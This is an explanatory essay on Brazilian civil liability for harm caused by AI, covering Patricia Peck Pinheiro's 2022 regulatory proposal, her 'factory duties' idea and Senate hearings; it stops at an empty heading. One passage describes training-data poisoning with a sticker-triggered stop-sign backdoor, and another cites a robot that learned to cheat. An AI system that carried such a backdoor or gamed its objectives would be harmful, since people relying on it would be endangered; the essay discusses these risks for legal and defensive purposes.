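# Patricia Peck Pinheiro on civil liability for harm caused by AI

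## How Brazilian law decides who pays for harm, and where Patricia Peck Pinheiro comes in

Patricia Peck Pinheiro is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in digital law, the application of the existing branches of law to digital life. She is the founding partner and chief executive of Peck Advogados, a law firm that advises companies, and wrote the textbook *Direito Digital*. Her 2018 doctorate at the University of São Paulo was on intellectual property and AI. According to Pinheiro (2022), *Constribuição*, a proposal on AI regulation that she and four colleagues sent to the Senate, she created the Instituto iStart in 2010, which works with schools to train teachers and pupils in digital ethics and safety.

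Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for damage, separate from criminal punishment and regulatory fines. When an AI system causes the damage, the possible payers are the developer, who builds the system or has it built for the market; the deployer, who uses it in its own business or service; and the user, who encounters it as a consumer or an employee. The general rules come from statutes that predate current AI systems: the Civil Code of 2002, the Consumer Code of 1990 and the data protection law of 2018. A bill before Congress, PL 2338/2023, would add rules written for AI.

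### Fault, presumed fault and strict liability

A claim for damages in Brazil normally has four elements: the defendant acted or failed to act (conduct), the victim suffered a loss (damage), the conduct caused the loss (causation), and the defendant acted with intent or carelessness (fault). Under article 186 of the Civil Code (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei 10406 10 janeiro 2002*, 2002), anyone who violates a right and harms another person through a voluntary act or omission, negligence or imprudence commits an unlawful act. This applies even if the harm is purely moral, which in Brazilian law means distress, humiliation or another loss with no market price. Article 927 obliges the wrongdoer to repair the damage. Under this fault-based liability, the victim has to prove all four elements.

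Under the sole paragraph of article 927, the victim doesn't have to prove fault in two situations: where a statute says so, and where the activity that the defendant normally carries on creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. Under this rule, called strict liability, the victim must still prove damage and causation, but the defendant is liable even after taking every precaution. The paragraph doesn't list risky activities, so judges have to decide which ones qualify. They could easily include operating a self-driving car, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice is a much harder case.

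Presumed fault falls between the two. The law assumes the defendant was careless, and the defendant escapes liability by proving due care. Gastaldo (2025), a São Paulo state attorney, explains in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial* how Brazilian law came to have all three. From the nineteenth century on, railways, cars and factories multiplied accidents, and the victims knew far less than the manufacturers and carriers about what had gone wrong. Courts first became lenient about proof of fault, then began to presume fault, and legislators finally removed the requirement in one sector after another, including nuclear power and aviation. The last two steps can be hard to tell apart. Gastaldo counts the 1912 railway decree as strict liability, while Carlos Roberto Gonçalves, the jurist he quotes on this history, gives the railway law as an example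 of presumed fault.

Several other articles of the Civil Code matter for AI. Under article 931, businesses are liable for damage caused by products they put into circulation, even without fault, subject to special statutes. Employers are liable for harm their employees cause in their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong (articles 932 and 933). Where several people commit the same wrong, article 942 makes them jointly liable, so the victim may collect the whole sum from any one of them. If the victim's own carelessness contributed to the harm, the judge takes it into account when setting the compensation (article 945).

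### The Consumer Code

Most people harmed by a commercial AI product would look first to the Consumer Code, because it makes strict liability the rule. Article 12, as published in Senado Federal's *Código de Defesa do Consumidor e normas correlatas*, makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers liable, regardless of fault, for damage caused by product defects, including design defects and inadequate information about use and risks. Article 14 makes service providers liable on the same basis.

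Liability then depends on whether the product was defective. A product is defective when it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect, given its presentation, its foreseeable uses and risks, and when it entered the market. It does not become defective just because a better product appears. Because the test concerns the product, nobody has to show which engineer made which mistake.

The supplier has few defences and has to prove them. A manufacturer avoids liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market, that the defect does not exist, or that the consumer or a third party was solely to blame. A service provider can use only the last two defences. Bessa and Nunes (2023), an appeals judge and a law professor, point out in *Inteligência artificial (IA) e danos ao consumidor* that the statute itself reverses the burden of proof here, without a court order. In their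 example, a car crashes after its driver has taught its AI badly, and the manufacturer has to prove the bad teaching. Article 6 also lets a judge reverse the burden of proof on other facts if the consumer's account is plausible or the consumer is in a weak position to prove it.

Joint liability under the Code is broad, but it does not automatically cover everyone who handled the product. Articles 7 and 25 make everyone who caused the damage liable for all of it, and article 25 also voids contract terms that exclude or reduce the duty to pay. Article 12 covers accidents, such as a voice assistant starting a fire. Bessa and Nunes stress that the claim in these cases is first against the manufacturer. A shop is liable in the cases listed in article 13, such as when nobody can identify the manufacturer. If the product merely fails to work as advertised, as when a voice assistant does not recognise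 its owner's voice, article 18 makes every supplier in the chain jointly liable.

One paragraph of article 25 seems to fit AI almost as written. If a component causes damage, its manufacturer and the company that built it into the product or service are jointly liable. Read literally, this would make a bank that builds another company's language model into its customer service jointly liable with the model's developer for damage the model causes. This is an inference from the wording, and the developer could object that a model running on its own servers is not a component.

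Article 17 treats all victims of the event as consumers, so bystanders have the same protection as buyers. As Gastaldo notes, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car can sue its manufacturer without proving fault. The claim expires five years after the victim learns of the damage and who caused it, compared with three years for an ordinary civil claim.

Independent professionals, such as doctors and lawyers in private practice, are an exception, because article 14, paragraph 4 makes their personal liability depend on fault. A patient whose doctor relied on a mistaken AI diagnosis would have to show that the doctor was careless in relying on it, which makes the case against the doctor harder than one against the company that made the tool. In Gastaldo's view, the use of AI does not by itself change which liability regime applies, and the doctor or hospital may be able to recover what they pay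 from the company that sold the system.

The Code protects only those who acquire or use a product as its final recipient, and the bystanders covered by article 17. A company that buys an AI system to run its own operations may fall outside it, and so may a job applicant rejected by a recruiter's software. They would have to rely on the Civil Code and on a judge's view of what counts as a risky activity.

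### Personal data

Many AI systems use data about people to make decisions about them, so the data protection law, the LGPD, applies. Article 42 (official text on gov.br) requires a controller, who decides how to process the data, or a processor, who does so on the controller's behalf, to repair any damage they cause by processing personal data in violation of data protection law. The processor is jointly liable if it breaks the law or departs from the controller's lawful instructions. All controllers directly involved in the processing that caused the damage are also jointly liable. The judge may reverse the burden of proof here too.

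Article 43 exempts from liability those who prove that they did not process the data, that they broke no rule, or that the data subject or a third party was exclusively to blame. Article 44 treats processing as irregular when it breaks the law or lacks the security that the data subject can expect. Under article 45, consumer law governs violations in consumer relations. Scholars disagree on whether these rules create fault-based or strict liability. The need for a violation points towards fault, but the defences closely resemble those in the Consumer Code, which points towards strict liability.

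### Why AI makes proof difficult

Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove fault but must still prove causation. Where the law still requires proof of fault, AI makes fault unusually hard to prove.

Carelessness is hard to prove partly because AI systems are opaque. In deep learning, a system passes raw data through many layers of calculation, and even its developer may be unable to explain why a given input led to a given output. A victim who must prove carelessness has to identify a failure, such as poor training data, a test the developer skipped, or a deployer's use of the system for the wrong task, but the evidence is in the defendants' files. Article 20 of the LGPD entitles people to ask for the criteria behind a fully automated decision, but the controller may withhold commercial and industrial secrets.

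Gastaldo retells a British case that shows how much harm faulty software can do. In 1999 the Post Office bought Horizon, an accounting program by Fujitsu, for its thirteen thousand branches. When the screen froze during a payment and the operator pressed the enter key repeatedly, the program recorded each press as a new payment. The books no longer matched the tills, and courts convicted more than 900 franchisees of theft, fraud and similar crimes. Gastaldo argues that in Brazil the franchisees would have had a strict liability claim under the Constitution, which makes public bodies and providers of public services liable for damage their agents cause, even without fault. But strict liability helps only people who know that the software harmed them, and the Horizon defect took 16 years to come to light even though the program was conventional software, with code that engineers could read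 line by line.

Bessa and Nunes are less troubled by opacity. They argue that it can be overcome because most of the risk comes from the choice and preparation of the training data, which people control. This is a good reason to hold developers responsible, but it is less help to a claimant under article 186, who has no access to that data.

Some systems also keep changing after release as they adapt to new data and users. The Consumer Code's test for a defect refers to when the product entered the market, so a developer could argue that the system was safe then and learned the harmful behaviour later from its owner. Article 12 does not settle whether that argument would succeed. The better reading is probably that a product that can learn to be dangerous was unsafe from the start, because the test also covers foreseeable risks, but this is an inference and a court could disagree.

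The number of contributors can also make liability hard to assign. One company may train a model, another adapt it, a third build it into a device and a fourth sell the service that runs on the device, while the customer supplies the instructions. Bessa and Nunes imagine a house whose AI leaves the front door open, and a thief who walks in. They follow the view that Brazilian law counts as a legal cause only what is directly and immediately linked to the damage. A lawyer could argue that the open door caused the loss, or that the thief did and the manufacturer owes nothing, and Bessa and Nunes consider both positions defensible. They add that this is a general problem of causation, which would also arise with an ordinary faulty lock. That is true of the open door, but when several connected devices come from different makers, the victim may not know which one failed. Bessa and Nunes concede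 that such cases are more complex on the facts.

Gastaldo rejects the separate argument that an autonomous machine breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm, and so do Bessa and Nunes. Bessa and Nunes treat AI as an instrument, like a car, a knife or an insecticide, and consider the machine's error to be the supplier's error. They rely partly on a description of AI as a tool for narrow, well-defined tasks, which has become less accurate since 2023. Gastaldo gives a stronger reason, that somebody developed the system or put it to use for their own purposes, however autonomous it is. *A nova fronteira do Direito* (2024), an article from the Brazilian law firm BMA, reaches a similar result by comparing AI with animals. Under article 936 of the Civil Code, an animal's owner or keeper pays for the harm it does unless the victim was at fault or the event was force majeure. The comparison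 shows who pays only if we know who the "keeper" of a generative AI system is, and BMA leaves that question to the courts.

Because of these difficulties, the main dispute in Brazil over AI liability is whether to require proof of fault or impose strict liability. An earlier bill, PL 21/2020, would have made fault-based liability the default. In October 2021 a group of jurists objected in an open letter to the Senate that victims would find it practically impossible to prove fault along the chain of development and operation. Four months later another group replied, in the legal news outlet *Consultor Jurídico*, that strict liability would discourage companies from investing in AI and using it. The Senate then had a commission of jurists examine that bill and two others, and Peck Pinheiro sent her proposal to this commission in 2022.

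## Her Direito Digital framework and her 2022 proposal on liability

In her textbook *Direito Digital*, Peck Pinheiro treats digital law as an evolution of law, not a self-contained set of rules. Under this approach, a lawyer handling a dispute about a website or a data leak starts from contract or consumer law. If an AI system causes damage, the lawyer first asks which existing rule on compensation applies, and only then whether Congress needs to write a new one.

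Among the existing rules, she prefers the theory of risk, which she writes has "greater applicability" in digital law, in a passage from the 2013 edition of the textbook quoted by Ferreira (2022) in *A internet das coisas e a inteligência artificial*. Under this theory, which is the basis of strict liability, whoever creates a risk through their activity, usually for profit, pays for the damage it does. She explains that the theory arose with industrialisation to deal with damage where fault is not required, and that it rests on a balance of interests and on general fairness. She adds that it applies "in certain situations", so she does not propose strict liability for everything that happens online.

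Ferreira, who wrote his monograph while taking a course for future judges in the state of Paraíba, uses the passage to support strict liability for AI, but Pinheiro was writing about digital law as a whole. The passage does not settle whose risk counts when one company trains a model and another earns money by offering it to customers. No later book, column or interview has been found in which she applies the 2013 passage to AI.

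### The liability section of the 2022 proposal

The Senate's commission of jurists asked the public for written contributions. On 13 May, Peck Pinheiro (2022) submitted *Contribuições para regulação de inteligência artificial*, a 40-page document that she and four colleagues had signed. After the commission extended its deadline, she replaced it with a 48-page version on 10 June. Section 4.1 of both versions is about civil liability regimes, but she and her colleagues do not choose one. They do not say whether a victim should have to prove fault, whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay, or whether the answer should depend on how risky the system is. At the end of both versions, they list a model of liability among the gaps in the bills.

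Section 4.1 makes an argument about what lawmakers should take into account. The June version begins with the three bills before the commission. PL 21/2020 would have made developers and operators of AI systems responsible according to their functions. PL 5.051/2019 would have made the "supervisor" of an AI system responsible, without defining the term, and PL 872/2021 did not address responsibility. For comparison, Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues quote article 24 of the draft European AI regulation, which gives a manufacturer the same duties as the supplier of a high-risk AI system if it sells certain products containing that system under its own name. The article is a weak guide to compensation because it covers who must make the system comply with the regulation, and a system that complies can still hurt someone.

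The next part of the argument concerns machine learning, whose outputs may be unpredictable because two copies of the same algorithm can start from the same data, work in different settings and learn different things. Both examples come from Filipe Medon's 2019 book on AI and civil liability. At the Magna science centre in Rotherham, England, researchers put robots in a 200-square-metre arena, where one team hunted the other and drained its energy. They unintentionally left a robot called Gaak unsupervised for 15 minutes, and it found an exit and reached the car park, where a car hit it. The other example is a winged robot at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. According to the proposal, in 2002 it learned to fly in three hours without instructions for flying, and learned to cheat by using objects to move its wings.

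From these examples, Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues conclude that unpredictability is closely connected to the elements of civil liability and might even release the defendant under the theory of development risk. Ferreira quotes the jurist Marcelo Junqueira Calixto, who defines a development risk as one that the most advanced science could not detect when the product entered the market and that people discovered only after a period of use.

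Pinheiro ends the section by arguing that lawmakers should also settle criminal liability and the liability of suppliers and customers in different contexts, but she warns against making it burdensome or impossible to develop and use AI.

The only new material in the June version is the passage on unpredictability and development risk. It replaced a sentence that called liability extremely relevant, mainly for reasons of legal certainty. The warning about cost is the same in the May and June versions. The revision therefore made the section somewhat more favourable to defendants, but the five lawyers only mention the development risk defence as a possibility, citing Medon, and do not ask the commission to write it into the law.

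### Does unpredictability excuse the developer?

The two robots are poor support for a development-risk defence, which Calixto defines as covering only risks that nobody could have known. Gaak escaped while nobody was watching it, which looks like ordinary carelessness by the people in charge. The Chalmers experiment was twenty years old when Peck Pinheiro cited it in 2022, so a developer could hardly claim by then that nobody knew learning systems find shortcuts their makers did not plan. People may not be able to predict what a system will do next, but the general risk that it will do something unplanned is well known.

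The defence is stronger when a model has a flaw that no test available at its release could reveal. A developer that had run every test could fairly ask what else it should have done. But the victim could not have discovered the flaw either, and would bear the whole loss, while a company can usually spread it over its customers through prices or insurance. Peck Pinheiro gives a similar balance of interests in the textbook as a reason for the theory of risk.

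The June addition does not necessarily contradict the textbook. A development-risk defence matters mainly under strict liability, because under fault-based liability a defendant who could not have known about a risk was not careless and needs no special defence. One could therefore read the two texts together as supporting strict liability with an exception for unknowable risks. This is an inference, as she has not put it in those words. Five people signed the proposal, so some of its wording may not be hers.

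An argument in Ferreira's monograph makes the exception look worse for victims. Strict liability under the Consumer Code requires a defect. An AI system may make a harmful decision even though its sensors, software and algorithm all work as designed, and the manufacturer would then argue that there was no defect. Ferreira therefore prefers the Civil Code's rule on risky activities, under which the victim need not prove fault or a defect. A judge might well call such a product defective anyway. But if the judge accepted the manufacturer's argument, the victim would lose under the Consumer Code even without a development-risk defence, and adding one would give the manufacturer a second way to avoid liability.

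### Who might have to pay

In section 3.3, on the review of automated decisions, Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues come closest to saying who should pay. They write that every AI must have someone who takes responsibility for it, whether the manufacturer, the owner, the "AI agent", the user or a third party. They add that the law might also require insurance for some uses. Both versions of the proposal give the same list. Elsewhere, the proposal uses "AI agents" to mean the people who design and develop systems, so the manufacturer and the AI agent roughly correspond to the developer, and the owner will often be the deployer. This matching is an inference, since the proposal does not define the five roles.

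The list doesn't rank the five parties or divide liability among them. This matters a great deal to someone hit by a self-driving car, who might be able to hold all five jointly liable or might have to work out which one caused the accident. A rule that somebody must be liable protects victims only if it also makes clear whom to sue.

Just before the list, the five lawyers ask whether the law should recognise an "electronic personality", which would let an AI system have its own rights and obligations. They do not answer directly. The AI is among the possible defendants in their question but not in the list, which suggests that they expect a person or a company to pay. In June they added a set of principles from the legal scholar Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto. One supports this reading, because it holds that people should remain responsible for the development, deployment, use and results of AI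 systems. The same principle states that the current model of liability will have to change because AI develops autonomously, but it gives no new model.

Their warning about cost is reasonable, since a rule that made AI impossible to use would help few people. But liability rules only decide who bears a loss, and if the developer and the deployer do not pay, the victim does. Section 4.1 does not mention the difficulty of proving fault, although that was the objection in the 2021 open letter against PL 21/2020. Defenders of fault-based liability can fairly reply that a small deployer, such as a clinic that buys a diagnostic system, cannot inspect the model and might stop using the system if it had to pay for every error. Compulsory insurance could meet both concerns by paying victims and turning an unpredictable loss into a regular premium, but Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues give it only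 half a sentence and do not say who would have to buy it or whether the insurer would pay without proof of fault.

They also advise the commission against amending other statutes at this stage, which they consider unnecessary and reckless. This fits the thesis of *Direito Digital*, in which the Consumer Code and the Civil Code stay as they are and a new law of principles works alongside them. It fits less well with two other passages, where they write that current laws do not yet cover these questions and that the legal order is out of date on AI. Those statements are exaggerated for a consumer injured by a defective product, because the Consumer Code already applies.

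The old laws might not continue to apply in full even if they were left unchanged. Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues rely on the principle that a special law prevails over a general one when two laws of equal rank conflict. If the AI law contained a weaker liability rule, a company could argue that the AI law had displaced the Consumer Code for AI products. Consumer lawyers would answer that the Code is the special law for consumers. The proposal lists the relationship with the Consumer Code as a gap but does not resolve it.

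### Distributed self-regulation

Most of the proposal is about preventing harm. In May Peck Pinheiro called its central idea *Autorregulação Distribuída*, or distributed self-regulation, after Paul Baran's 1964 model of a communication network in which every point connects to the others. In June she and her colleagues called the model "hybrid" and kept most of its structure. Congress would write ethical principles and minimum requirements for all AI systems. Existing sector regulators would write and enforce more detailed rules for the riskier systems, each through its own AI ethics committee, and a national commission would coordinate them. The proposal includes no new regulator for AI alone.

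The name "self-regulation" is slightly misleading, because public authorities would do much of the regulating. Companies and industry associations would add their own codes of conduct, but Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues do not expect much from codes alone. They cite research showing that developers generally ignore ethical codes unless a sector body can enforce them.

The June version sorts AI systems into five bands.

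| Risk band | Typical systems | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Systems that endanger life or could perpetuate discrimination in criminal justice | Banned from the market, with supervised testing allowed |
| Elevated | Systems that steer decisions affecting human life; European examples include biometric identification and recruitment | Sector rules and continuous risk assessment |
| Relevant | Credit scoring and other automated decisions about access to services | Sector rules and continuous risk assessment |
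| Mitigated | Systems that generate or alter images, audio or video | General law and existing bodies, such as the consumer and data protection authorities |
| Low | Systems that bring benefits and fit none of the other bands | General law only |

The bands determine who writes the rules and how closely a developer has to monitor a system. Neither version uses them to decide who pays for damage or whether the victim must prove fault. The ranking would matter if a later law reserved strict liability for the highest bands. Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues think the European draft went too far in treating effects on fundamental rights as high risk. They put credit scoring one band lower because they think a decision about how much to lend should not be in the same band as a decision about how long someone stays in prison. That is true of the two decisions as they describe them, but under such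 a law a person wrongly refused credit could have a harder claim to prove than a person wrongly rejected for a job.

A system of sector rules can also treat similar cases differently. Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues worry that sectors with better-equipped authorities may be regulated more strictly, and that finance could end up with heavier burdens than other sectors. They therefore want general criteria in the law itself. Victims face the same problem, although Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues do not discuss it. Under fault-based liability, a broken rule is good evidence of carelessness. A bank customer might be able to cite a detailed rule that the bank ignored, while a job applicant harmed by a similar mistake might find that no authority had written one. Strict liability would reduce this difference because victims would not need to show that anyone had broken a rule.

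The national commission could bring the sector rules closer together, but it probably could not fill the gap in liability. Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues argue that under the Constitution regulators may add detail to a law but may not create new obligations. If so, neither a sector authority nor the commission could introduce a duty to compensate people without proof of fault. Congress would have to create that duty, or judges would have to decide case by case whether an AI system is a risky activity under the Civil Code. The liability regime is therefore one of the few parts of the plan that lawmakers cannot leave to regulators.

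### Human intervention, assessments and audits

Three of the preventive measures would affect a claim for damages, though they are not liability rules. In the section on human intervention, Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues ask whom we would hold responsible if an AI harmed a person. They propose to avoid this dilemma by involving people in training the system, using it and correcting its errors. They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that would stop AI from developing any autonomy. They distinguish such approval from "supervised autonomy", in which a person can always take over. They want the law to provide for human intervention in specific cases, such as bias or serious risk to fundamental rights.

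A human supervisor gives the victim somebody to blame, but it may be the wrong person. Ferreira describes the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver inside. Investigators at first cleared the company and turned to the driver, although some suspected that the car's sensors had detected the woman and the software had treated her as a false alarm. Ferreira concludes that as long as a human is present, attention goes to human error rather than the technology. The employer would still have to answer for the driver's conduct, so this shift of attention benefits a developer more when another company uses its system and employs the supervisor.

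For systems in the relevant and elevated bands, the developer or deployer would have to carry out written impact assessments at regular intervals. Each assessment would require them to identify known and foreseeable risks, estimate the consequences of foreseeable misuse, take measures against those risks and record the ones that remained. In court, this record could show that a company knew about a danger and did nothing, or that it took every reasonable precaution, which would help the company under fault-based liability or presumed fault. The record would also weaken a development-risk defence, because the company could not easily claim that a risk it had recorded was unknowable.

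Audits could help victims prove causation. In one of Ferreira's hypothetical cases, the driver of a partly autonomous car reacts in time but the system does not respond, and only an expert examination of the software and its activity log can show what happened. Peck Pinheiro and her colleagues want the law to set minimum requirements for audits by independent, technically competent outside auditors. In June they added that a national observatory could carry out technical audits. They would also allow a special audit when a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining its system.

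These audits matter more because the five lawyers accept that some systems will remain hard to explain. They write that a strict duty to explain could make certain systems much less accurate, so lawmakers have to weigh this against users' fundamental rights and also provide for civil liability. Liability therefore has a larger role here than in section 4.1, because compensation would partly make up for an explanation the user never gets. But to claim compensation, the user would need evidence from inside the system, and the proposal gives injured people no right to see the audit reports or impact assessments.

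## Duties that an AI system should meet before it leaves the factory

In 2023 and 2024 Peck Pinheiro spoke at two public hearings of the Senate's temporary committee on AI, which was examining PL 2338/2023. At both she asked for a law that specifies what developers must build into an AI system before they release it. She calls these requirements *obrigações de fábrica*, or factory duties. The May 2022 version of her proposal included an early form of the idea, listing minimum requirements for high-risk AI among the topics for the law. She dropped that item in June. When she returned to the idea in October 2023, she wanted factory duties for any AI system, whatever its risk.

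### Knowing the law

The hearing of 26 October 2023 was about the central aspects of AI regulation, and its agenda included liability regimes. According to the transcript, Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Peck Pinheiro spoke by video for the Instituto iStart and said that Brazil needed an AI law but should start with the essentials, because technology changes faster than Congress can legislate.

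Her main argument starts from the old rule that nobody may excuse a breach of the law by claiming not to know it (article 3 of the LINDB, the statute on how Brazilian laws apply). She argued that an AI system or an algorithm should not be able to escape responsibility this way either. For example, she would not allow a smart car to leave the factory "without knowing the national traffic code".

The smart car would have to know the rules in advance, which is more than the old rule in article 3 requires of people. Most people know very little of the law, and article 3 only stops them from using their ignorance as an excuse. A driving licence is a closer comparison, because the state tests candidates on the traffic code before it lets them drive.

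She also wanted to require developers to build in visual signals and, for accessibility, sounds that identify an AI system as artificial. She connected this duty with deepfakes and fraud, and said she had taken part in tests of ways to tell an AI from a person. Such methods might need as much data as possible, perhaps even a heartbeat, which AI was not yet copying. She therefore warned that a rule in PL 2338 always requiring developers to process as little data as possible could make it harder to protect people from impersonation.

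Her other two duties were to report and to cooperate with authorities. She covered both in part of a sentence and did not say what the system should report or to whom. If she meant that developers should report dangers in their own products, article 10 of the Consumer Code already requires suppliers who discover a danger after release to tell the authorities and consumers. But the word she used, *denúncia*, usually means reporting an offence. Under that reading, a car could have to alert the police whenever its owner broke the speed limit, which would make it much more intrusive.

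### Cybersecurity and poisoned data

Peck Pinheiro attended the hearing of 1 July 2024 on classifying AI systems by risk as a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee. In Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), she ends by asking for minimum factory requirements, above all for cybersecurity. She had used many AI products over the previous two years and thought the law had to require a common standard. She also thought the draft had too much detail about particular technologies and too little about what developers must build in.

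Her example was data poisoning, which she called one of the most serious risks she had seen. An attacker adds corrupted examples to a system's training data so that it learns something false. If someone added thousands of pictures of stop signs labelled as speed limits to a car maker's training data, the finished car might drive through a junction without stopping. The owner could not see the problem, and ordinary tests might miss it if the attacker had mislabelled only stop signs with a particular sticker.

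Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired the hearing, agreed with her. He said that developers should include security from the start of a project, and that this principle belonged in the main text of the law because it would not change in five or ten years.

A duty to guard against poisoning could matter a great deal in a claim for damages, although she did not discuss this. A manufacturer sued under the Consumer Code would argue that the attacker was solely to blame. If the law required protection and the manufacturer had none, the attacker would no longer be the only one at fault. Brazilian courts already treat banks similarly. Under Precedent 479 of the Superior Court of Justice, banks are strictly liable for fraud by third parties in banking operations because such fraud is a risk of their business.

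### Who pays when a developer breaks the duty?

Congress could impose factory duties on developers without changing the liability regime, which determines who pays for damage and what the victim has to prove. For example, it could punish a breach only with a fine. The Senate's earlier commission of jurists treated liability regimes as a separate subject and held a panel on them on 13 May 2022 (Senado Federal, 2022).

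Peck Pinheiro spoke only once at the October 2023 hearing and named neither strict nor fault-based liability. In July 2024 she left before the closing remarks. She does not say in either transcript who should compensate the victim when a developer breaches a duty that it should have met before the system left the factory.

Her example of a smart car can show how much depends on the answer, though the analysis here is an inference from the statutes, not something she said. Under article 70 of the Traffic Code, pedestrians who are still on a crossing when the light turns green for cars keep their right of way. Suppose a manufacturer adapts a self-driving car for Brazil but leaves this rule out of the software. When the light turns green, the car moves off and hits a woman who is still crossing.

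Without a factory duty, a victim relying on fault-based liability must show that a careful company would have included the missing traffic rule in its software. With a factory duty, she can compare the software with the Traffic Code. Brazilian lawyers call this kind of fault *culpa contra a legalidade*, fault through breach of a legal rule, and often use it against drivers who break the Traffic Code. A factory duty would let victims use it against the company that wrote the software.

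The victim would still have to prove causation. If the car's sensors never detected her, the missing rule may have made no difference. She would need the car's log to find out, and Peck Pinheiro did not include record-keeping among the factory duties. A duty to cooperate with authorities might get the log to the police, but not necessarily to the victim.

Under the risk clause of the Civil Code, liability does not depend on fault, but the woman must persuade the judge that the manufacturer's activity is risky. A special duty for self-driving cars might help her by suggesting that Congress thought them dangerous, but a duty for every AI system would not, because it would also cover low-risk systems such as spam filters.

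Her easiest claim is under the Consumer Code. People can reasonably expect a car sold in Brazil to follow Brazilian traffic rules, so the manufacturer would struggle to show that the car had no defect and would probably lose even without a factory duty. The duty would add more in a data poisoning case, where a judge may be unsure how much protection people can expect.

### A skipped update and an altered setting

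Suppose the manufacturer then notices the mistake and releases an update, but the car's owner ignores it for three months. The owner was careless and may have to pay. The manufacturer would probably still be liable under the Consumer Code, because it sold the car without the rule and so the owner is not solely to blame. The woman could claim the whole sum from the manufacturer, which could then try to recover part of it from the owner. A factory duty would strengthen her case, because the manufacturer would have breached it on the day of the sale.

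The result could be different if the car had every rule when it was sold and Congress later changed the Traffic Code, because the manufacturer would have met its duty at the factory. Peck Pinheiro spoke of a duty to know the laws "in force", which could include later changes, but she did not mention updates. A law based on her idea would need to say how long the manufacturer must provide updates and whether a car may still drive itself when its owner has not installed one.

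In another version, a delivery company buys a fleet of these cars with the correct software and changes a setting so that they move off faster at green lights. The delivery company is now the obvious defendant, because changing the setting is good evidence of carelessness and a judge could easily find that running driverless cars all day is a risky activity. The manufacturer would argue that the delivery company was solely to blame. That argument is convincing if the delivery company broke through a lock to reach the setting, but much less so if the manufacturer offered the setting in a menu.

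A factory duty could help the manufacturer here, which could use proof of compliance to shift blame to the delivery company. The duty would not apply to the delivery company, because it does not make the system. Peck Pinheiro placed the duty of self-identification on the developer when she explained it in October, and she proposed no matching duties for deployers at either hearing. This leaves out much of what can go wrong with a system that deployers can adjust.

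### Objections

An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot owe a duty or plead ignorance of the law. Peck Pinheiro's argument is therefore a category mistake if read literally, but it makes sense as shorthand for a duty on the company, which is how she described self-identification. A company already cannot plead ignorance of the law, but the factory duty would also require it to deal with the law before the sale, when correcting the software is cheap and nobody has been hurt.

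The law is hard to put into software. A speed limit is a number, but article 28 of the Traffic Code requires drivers to drive with the attention and care that safety demands, and no list of instructions captures that completely. At the October hearing, Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a professor at the University of São Paulo, criticised the bill for assuming that developers can turn everything in AI into a fully traceable formula. Being able to state the rules also doesn't ensure that a system follows them, so a language model may recite the Traffic Code perfectly and still drive badly.

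The best reply is to test what the system does. Pontes, a former test pilot, told the same hearing that the makers of an automatic landing system must show an accident rate of about one in a billion landings before it can carry passengers. A regulator could likewise put a car through thousands of crossings and count its mistakes. This works for cars because the relevant law is fairly clear, but it works badly for a general chatbot, which may receive questions about tax, divorce and fishing permits. A duty on "any" AI to know the laws in force is therefore too broad.

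A company that met every requirement could use this as a defence against victims' claims. This defence would often succeed under fault-based liability, because the company could show that it did what Congress considered careful. It would be weaker under the Consumer Code, which does not list compliance among the defences. Marcela Mattiuzzo, who represented the competition and consumer institute Ibrac in October, gave seat belts as an example of a regulation that is worth its costs. A car maker that fits seat belts still has to pay compensation if the brakes fail. Congress could apply the same principle to AI by stating that the factory duties are a minimum and do not limit compensation. Peck Pinheiro called them minimum requirements in July 2024 but did not propose such a clause.

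Developers object to being held liable for what other people do with a tool. Adriana Rollo, speaking for the International Association of Artificial Intelligence, said in the October Senado Federal transcript that nobody holds a knife manufacturer liable for a stabbing. She was particularly concerned about a developer who puts a technology on the market and then has no further part in distributing or using it. Leonardo Parentoni, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, made the same comparison for software that reads medical images, because the doctor still makes the decision.

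Factory duties answer this objection better than Rollo's comparison suggests. A knife maker has to pay if the blade flies off the handle, and factory duties would help courts distinguish bad use from bad manufacture. They would also be fairly lenient on the developer Rollo has in mind, who would have a known list to meet while still controlling the product. Parentoni's example is less convincing if somebody has poisoned the training data, because the doctor who makes the final decision has no way of knowing that the software learned from false images.

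General-purpose models are the hardest case because their developers do not know how other companies will use them. Carlos Affonso de Souza, who represented the Brazilian internet association Abranet in October, pointed to foundation models such as GPT and Llama, which other companies adapt for many products. He doubted that the bill's two roles, supplier and operator, covered everyone involved. It would make little sense to test GPT on the Traffic Code just because someone might one day put it in a car.

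Congress could divide the duties. The developer of the foundation model would protect its training data and make the system identify itself as artificial, since neither duty depends on how the model is eventually used. The company that builds the model into a car would ensure that the car follows the Traffic Code. Regulators already check some finished products. Estela Aranha, an adviser at the Ministry of Justice, told the October hearing that the FDA, the American medical regulator, asks makers of AI devices where their data came from, how they protect the device and how it performs in realistic clinical conditions.

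Dividing the duties would also protect small companies from a requirement they could not meet. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the Brazilian startup Talisman IA, said in the July Senado Federal transcript that startups use models from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google much as drivers use a petrol station. Such a startup cannot inspect the training data for poison. Costa-Ribeiro thought the Civil Code and the Consumer Code already dealt with harm well enough. But if a poisoned model injured someone, the startup would be the easiest company for the victim to find and sue in Brazil, and it would have to recover the money from a much larger developer abroad. A factory duty on that developer would at least give the startup a specific breach to rely on.

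## The liability rules of PL 2338/2023 and her criticisms of the bill

The original 2023 version of PL 2338/2023 made the liability regime for AI depend on how risky the system is. The text that the Senate approved in December 2024 instead applies the Civil Code and the Consumer Code to most cases. Peck Pinheiro criticised a draft from June 2024. Her objections to its risk classes would have mattered more for compensation under the original bill.

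### Strict liability for high-risk systems

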